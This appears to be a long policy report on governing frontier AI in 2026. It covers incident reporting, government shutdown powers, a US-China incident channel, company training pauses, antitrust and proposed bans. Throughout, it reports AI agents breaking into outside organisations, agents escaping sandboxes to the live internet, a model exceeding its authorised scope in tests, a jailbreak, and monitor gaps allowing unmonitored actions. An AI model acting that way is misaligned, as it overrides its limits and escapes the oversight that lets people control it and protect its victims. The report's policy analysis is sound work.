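The obvious remedy seems to be requiring developers to report incidents, and several laws already do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours.

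These deadlines run from the moment the company learns of the incident, so their effect depends on how closely it watches its own agents. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare intrusion after a week, Australia would have heard by 28 June under a 72-hour rule, 74 days earlier than it did. If OpenAI had noticed only on 1 September, Australia would have heard six days earlier. In the Hugging Face case, a reporting duty on OpenAI would have changed nothing before 20 July because OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to report. It would probably have helped more if Hugging Face had reported to an agency that could order every frontier developer to search its logs that day.

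California's law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly enters a government website might do neither. Even a prompt report under that law would go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no obvious reason to notify the Australian government. A useful reporting duty would cover unauthorised access by an agent whether or not it hurt anyone, and would require the developer to tell the victim's government as well as its own.

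Working out who or what caused an emergency may take time, even with good reporting. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It looked like a cyberattack to many people. A government that blamed an AI system or a rival state in the first hours of such an outage could easily be wrong.

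### Who can order a model offline

The European Commission has the clearest written power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

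This power suits a problem that develops over weeks, because the Commission would normally evaluate the model and talk to the provider before making a formal request. The power to withdraw a model also concerns the European market, so a withdrawn model might keep running in American data centres. A product recall would not have affected the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they came out of a test environment.

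American law has no equivalent, so a president would have to adapt statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president take over or close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. Lawyers have argued for years about whether this power covers the internet, and using it to isolate a data centre would be very blunt. The Defense Production Act helps the government get industry to make what national defence needs, which is nearly the opposite of making a company stop. President Joe Biden used the act in 2023 to require reports on large training runs.

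The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. That requirement would make the act hard to use against a runaway system belonging to a US company. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the act is an even weaker basis for restricting a model than export law, partly because Congress has exempted "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

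### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

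The two models are the same system, but Fable has extra safeguards for public use. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. He compared the result to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the company's complaint that officials had given it only "verbal evidence".

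Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. For the Anthropic letter, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. As Harvard Law Review points out, the military-intelligence regulation is an odd basis for an order against foreigners of every nationality, and Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

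It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has in effect exported it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the weights. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also exempts object code, the form of a program that computers execute, from the rule on releases within the United States, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the original source code from it.

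The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Rozenshtein mentions another argument, that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That would be a better argument for a rule about dangerous answers than for a ban on the whole model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

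The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Around the same time, Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos to organisations the government had approved. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks in Fable and fix them, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*. The suspension therefore ended through negotiation after 18 days, and the legal theory behind it remains doubtful.

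The order showed that a government can get a widely used model switched off worldwide in one evening, at least when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and obeys. But it had serious faults as an emergency procedure. Commerce published no standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, and it acted while the company was in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, so people could reasonably suspect a political motive. Days earlier, Amodei had himself called for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

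The order was also aimed at customers. It let Anthropic's American staff keep running the models internally but shut out foreign researchers who might have helped fix the flaw. If OpenAI had received the same order on 11 July, the order's terms would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

US orders don't bind Chinese developers, and China may not believe a US explanation of an incident. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents entered other sites. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

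US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to AI. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same channel "for AI incidents", although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

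They also set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it under the existing arrangements for trade talks, and they held the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trade negotiators know each other and meet often, which is useful for a dialogue, but they are less obviously the right people to interpret server logs in an emergency. Nobody has announced who would answer an alert.

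The agreement also leaves most other practical questions open. The American proposal covered incidents that count as national security threats, but the White House did not define "incident" in its fact sheet, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

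The governments also want different things from the arrangement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, its spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead. These differences needn't prevent a warning, but an American official might hesitate to explain how an agent escaped if that revealed how a leading laboratory works.

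In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he also expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested that the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

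Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither Xi's reported remarks nor Bessent's account specifies what counts as an incident or who would answer an emergency call. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

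### What the Moscow line could and couldn't do

Journalists have compared the channel to the line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Washington had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The new line, which operators tested every hour, carried text between teleprinters so that leaders had time to think and translators could be accurate.

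The 1963 memorandum didn't define an emergency either, but it committed each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The two countries didn't specify which events required a message until 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The AI channel's lack of a definition therefore does not make it unworkable at this early stage, but its failure to name a recipient is a more serious omission.

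The line proved useful in the Middle East war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending were only going to the ship. He could say this with confidence because he knew what his aircraft were doing, whereas OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing during the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, and Beijing had called on the second day, an honest American official could only have promised to find out.

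A state that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could also blame a runaway agent. To be believed, the caller would need to supply evidence that the other side could check, such as the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. The other side might also refuse the call. China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which may make such refusals less likely, but a leader who wants to show anger can still refuse to answer.

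### Plans, exercises and shutdown procedures

The think tank RAND treats a loss of control over AI as a problem for emergency planners. Its report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) divides the response into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. It recommends that governments and developers agree in advance on the warning signs, who tells whom, and what measures follow.

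Judging by the events of 2026, such a plan should list people who can act at any hour, since the Hugging Face attack began on a Saturday and Commerce wrote to Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon. It should also list contacts in other countries, because the victim may be abroad. Each measure needs an agreed level of evidence. Cutting an agent's internet connection for a day does limited harm, so a credible suspicion should be enough. Withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people can use should require stronger evidence, unless the danger is immediate.

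Shutting down a system of agents takes some care. A workable procedure might run as follows:

1. Engineers cut the agents' outside connections but keep the machines running, so that the records in memory survive.
2. They cancel the passwords and access keys that the agents hold, including any the agents have stolen.
3. They stop the agents and save copies of the logs for investigators.
4. They search other data centres, cloud accounts and the victims' machines for copies of the model or programs it left behind.
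5. Someone outside the team that built the system decides when it may run again.

If the agents are doing damage inside the developer's own network, engineers should set aside the caution in the first step and turn the machines off, even though they would lose evidence. Officials and companies can rehearse such choices. RAND has run exercises in which participants play senior American officials who must respond to a deadly cyberattack before they know who or what is behind it.

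Customers also need plans for a shutdown. In June, companies that had built Fable into their software risked losing access to it without notice, and some may not have known which of their tools relied on it. The National Law Review advised them to trace every such connection, including those that switch automatically to the latest model. A prepared company could have moved its work to one of Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available. A hospital or an electricity company might need to fall back on a person who still knows how to do the job. Governments have less to fear from ordering a shutdown when more customers have backups like these.

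All this assumes that the developer can reach the system. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers three options for when an uncontrolled AI has already spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, or releasing other AI programs to hunt it down. The first two would do enormous damage to people who depend on computers, the third could create another uncontrolled system, and none is certain to work.

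## What happened when companies paused on their own?

A developer can stop training a model without a law, treaty or emergency order. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so more than once in 2026, each time only briefly.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it will apply to increasingly capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the revision, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

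There is some logic to this, because if a rival is about to build the same dangerous model, pausing doesn't keep the model out of the world and may leave it to someone less careful. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close, so the pledge no longer covers the cases where it would have been most useful. Anthropic now offers a vaguer assurance. Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to realise that it can't build AI safely and then stop.

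### What stopped and what continued

Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error. This stage is risky because a very capable model may have tools and a network connection during training.

| Company and date of the news | What stopped | How long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
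| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Probably its own models' break-ins |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model gained limited internet access |
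| OpenAI, 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead | The model overstepped its authority in tests |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the two-week pause in the past tense and gave no dates. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI mentioned no halt to pre-training. The company wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it began the largest run, but did not specify how much or who would judge it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it let the run go ahead ten days later. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Engadget wrote in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* that this might be OpenAI's last major model for a while.

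The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, it would therefore run 17 per cent less of that inference, equivalent to losing two months a year.

Anthropic's August halts came a month after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described the halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), so the halts did not keep new products from customers.

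OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Associated Press reported that the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems, and some of the agents escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults and resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October, according to a statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The word "internal" suggests that customers had access throughout.

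OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so a rival that had paused alongside it might have stayed paused three weeks longer. The day before that announcement, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

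During the same pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI then went straight to the next version. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Diario TI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has a high rating for self-improvement, the ability that most worries advocates of pacing.

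Anthropic's delay of its next model from November to January is the only pause not prompted by an incident. The company wants the time to protect its model weights against theft and to improve alignment. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Smaller research projects continue. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted its own use of one. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

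Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the run would otherwise have begun in November. Evaluators who work inside the company could in principle check such claims. But thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

### The cost of stopping alone

A company that pauses alone makes the whole sacrifice but gets only part of the benefit. If three companies contribute equally to the danger, one of them can remove at most a third of it by stopping, and the other two also become safer without giving anything up. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it in a six-week pause. All three might prefer that everyone slow down, yet keep racing because none of them can rely on the others to stop.

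OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during its September pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, Reuters reported. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, the day before the pause ended, though with restricted access at first, according to Business Today. Frontier models take months to develop, so these releases don't show that either company sped up to take advantage of the pause.

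OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it has published no estimate of it. It also complains that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The companies could solve this by agreeing on a common pace, but such an agreement may be illegal.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as automatically illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a pact to slow down AI could count as a limit on output. If a court decided that limiting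 output was the pact's sole purpose, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. The companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In a 1978 antitrust case, the Supreme Court rejected that argument because competitors can't defend an agreement to limit competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The argument for pacing AI development could face the same difficulty because it rests on a similar claim, that competition makes companies build AI less safely.

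Some lawyers think a well-designed agreement would survive an antitrust challenge. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down. He says in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that they could have emphasised shared safety protocols and treated release delays as a side effect.

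In a lawsuit filed on 18 September, four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. Their complaint cites no leaked documents because, they say, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) traces the public statements they rely on. Amodei wrote that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat these statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

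Their weak point is that the companies may not have agreed to pause. The pauses differed in timing, length and scope, and Google announced a new frontier model during OpenAI's longest company-wide training halt. Lehane's talks also appear to have been about safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

The same distinction explains why OpenAI could deny needing a waiver and also seek legal guidance. Lehane's denial was about coordination on safety. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l’IA è legale* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress how far antitrust law would allow an industry-wide slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow such a slowdown.

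The Justice Department could partly reassure companies with a business review letter, in which it tells them in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Stanley Woodward, the head of its Antitrust Division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He has also pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* observes that the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A business review letter also wouldn't prevent consumers from suing.

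Congress could block such suits with an antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow one that would cover only sharing information about threats such as loss of control, cyberattacks and theft by Chinese companies. Nearly all the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, though most wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. European carmakers, for example, worked together on cleaner exhaust technology, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about a billion dollars. AI companies with a shared safety standard might agree never to exceed it.

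The simplest solution is for the government to order the slowdown, because companies that each obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another.

### Whose interests the pauses serve

Some critics see the talk of slowing down as a business strategy. David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called their request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request as a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the companies want to keep out challengers. "That sure sounds like moat digging," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI contrasts Amodei's essays with Anthropic's lobbying, which he says aims for minimal oversight.

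The charge is more convincing against the exemption than against the pauses. A broad exemption could let the leading companies set the pace for everyone, whereas a company that pauses alone lets its challengers catch up. But a pause can still serve a company's commercial interests. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another break-in could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Both companies also filed confidentially to go public during the summer, at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and prospective shareholders would not welcome another incident.

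The security repairs were real, even though the companies acted out of self-interest. But pauses made for commercial reasons are unreliable, because a company will pause only while doing so is good for business.

### Do the pauses show that slowing is possible?

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop, at least briefly. OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for eleven days, found serious weaknesses in its defences and stayed in business. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence because no incident preceded it and the company had no clear lead at the time. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost.

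These pauses are much weaker evidence that companies could sustain the kind of halt the treaty proposals require. OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks, and Anthropic has so far committed to only about six weeks. Both companies kept selling their existing models, released new ones within months and decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. Competition seems to allow pauses that shrink a company's lead, but none of these pauses tested whether a company would give up its lead altogether.

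Anthropic may face that test in January. If its safeguards still fall short and the other laboratories keep training, extending the delay as Amodei promised could cause the company to lose its place at the frontier.

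## Which national laws would ban or slow frontier AI?

A law that slowed every frontier company in a country would spare each of them the disadvantage of stopping alone, but none of the main AI laws in force today requires a slowdown. American politicians, researchers and executives have proposed several laws that would, and they disagree widely about how much to stop.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

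Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas), chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the strictest proposal in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause development of other advanced models, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the rules under which development could resume. Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would hold companies to promises that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each made to stop or pause if they could not keep their technology safe.

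Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Today's frontier models arguably fit that description. The later version, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes AI that exceeds people across most domains. It also includes any system that could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

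The bill could still outlaw today's models because it also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text, identifies six such traits. Any one of them would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy the system, even inside a company. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

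The bill's sponsors have said that current models can hack into computers and automate research. If they are right, the bill would outlaw some models already in use, as Reason points out. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It would not pause small models, but it might pause the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by training the forbidden ability out of it. Deception would be hard to remove, since a model that can write a convincing fictional liar can probably also lie.

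The temporary pause depends on computing power instead. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the threshold at 10^25 operations, which is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and a fiftieth of the rough figure for GPT-6 Astra. The bill counts operations on both whole numbers and decimals, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by changing the number format. The new secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

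Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Taken literally, the ban on fine-tuning would prevent a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw.

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before deploying it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit related assets. People who recklessly violated certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years.

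### What a developer can know before training

A developer knows roughly how many operations a planned training run will take, but nobody can test whether a model outperforms people across most domains until the model exists. If it turns out to be ASI, the developer has already broken the law and built the system the law was meant to prevent.

The penalty for recklessness partly closes this gap. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor could use the previous model's results, the laboratory's own forecasts or internal warnings to argue that executives knew what the next run might produce. This would make companies cautious about any large run, but a jury would have to decide whether the risk was substantial, even though new abilities are hard to predict. The standard might also discourage people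 from writing down their worries, since an executive who believed ASI was decades away would be safer in court than one who had warned about it in an email.

The list of precursor traits is easier to apply because regulators can test a model that already exists. If they found a listed ability in one model, the developer would have to stop there, probably well short of ASI. This may be the most useful idea in the bill, but its wording leaves much to the department's judgment. For example, METR found that AI nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and lawyers could argue for years about whether that "greatly" accelerates research.

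Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. That bill would have to define the term by stating how much of the research people must still do themselves.

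Some people in the industry support the broad bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable agreement between the United States and China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

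On the right, Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers are serious but warns that a cabinet department with this much power could become politicised. That worry is reasonable because officials published no standard for the suspension of Anthropic's models in June. A law with written criteria should be better, but officials would keep much of the same discretion if the criterion is whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence.

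### Stopping the buildings

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would prohibit new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, introduced the bill on 25 March. The moratorium would also cover upgrades, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Converge Digest reports that, for the moratorium to be lifted, AI would also have to avoid displacing workers, raising electricity costs, or harming local communities and the environment. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced.

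A construction ban would slow frontier AI only gradually, because companies could move chips from serving customers to training. A company with a million H100s in buildings it already owned would need about five months to train a model with ten times the computing power used to train Astra. Even if a moratorium froze the hardware used for training, better methods would still make effective compute grow roughly threefold a year.

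Krueger, a co-author of the hardwired pause, argues that a ban on data centres is not enough and that governments should target the chips. Chips kept out of one building can go into another, possibly in a different country. The federal bill tries to prevent this by restricting exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections. A state moratorium is weaker than a national one because a company can build in another state.

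Several state politicians have nevertheless taken up the idea. Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, called for a moratorium and won re-election in November. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned for an immediate one and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. Data centres may be the right target for many of their voters. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes November's local votes against data centres mainly to concerns about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, which a construction ban addresses directly.

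### Pacing companies at home

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for pacing American companies. It had spent "the better part of a week" on them and considered none of them polished. The group would start with a crude measure that the government could impose almost immediately, then replace it with better ones as officials learned how to run them.

The government would first impose a crude pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. It would then either limit the share of computing power that a company may use to improve its models or restrict which models may help with AI research.

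A company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have 50,000 left for making models more capable if it had to reserve 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, as the group suggests. A run of Astra's size would take nine and a half months on those 50,000, compared with about two weeks on all the company's chips.

Auditors with extensive access to the company would check these shares. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the computing power set aside for safety research, so rivals would also get any capability advance hidden there. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really safety research, which is often a matter of opinion.

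A fixed share becomes less restrictive as a company buys more chips, because 5 per cent of a fleet twice the size is twice as many chips. The group therefore wants the government to measure how capable models are becoming and adjust the shares accordingly. It could perhaps use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Some of the tests would have to be private so that companies couldn't prepare for them.

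Besides slowing research, the nine-month waiting period would give researchers more time to discover that a model is misaligned before it could sabotage safety work or pass its own aims on to its successor.

The group prefers a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month. A company could then train stronger models whenever it had good evidence that they were safe. It would also have a reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient.

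The group admits that this option needs more preparation and may be hard to carry out well. Because risk estimates are subjective, a malicious or incompetent government could also misuse it more easily than a rule about computing power. Assessors have no past AI catastrophes to compare their estimates with. If one team puts a company's monthly risk at 0.3 per cent and another at 3 per cent, there may be no good way to decide which is right, yet the law would let the company continue under the first estimate and stop it under the second.

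### Amodei's outline

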